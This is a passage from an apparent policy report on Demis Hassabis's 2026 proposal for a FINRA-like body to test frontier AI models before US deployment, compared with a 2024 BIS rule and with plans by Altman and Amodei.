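Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further in July. He proposed a standards body that would also resemble FINRA, in what Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) called a personal manifesto. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone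 could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

That second stage is much stricter than anything BIS proposed. Under the 2024 rule, a company could have reported alarming test results and released the model anyway, because BIS would have had no power to block it. Hassabis's plan would need new legal authority, because Trump's June order does not authorize mandatory approval. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, compared the plan with those of OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and found that all three men wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role.

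Hassabis was still calling AI regulation and governance "very important" on 1 December 2026, when he publicly backed remarks on AI by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).
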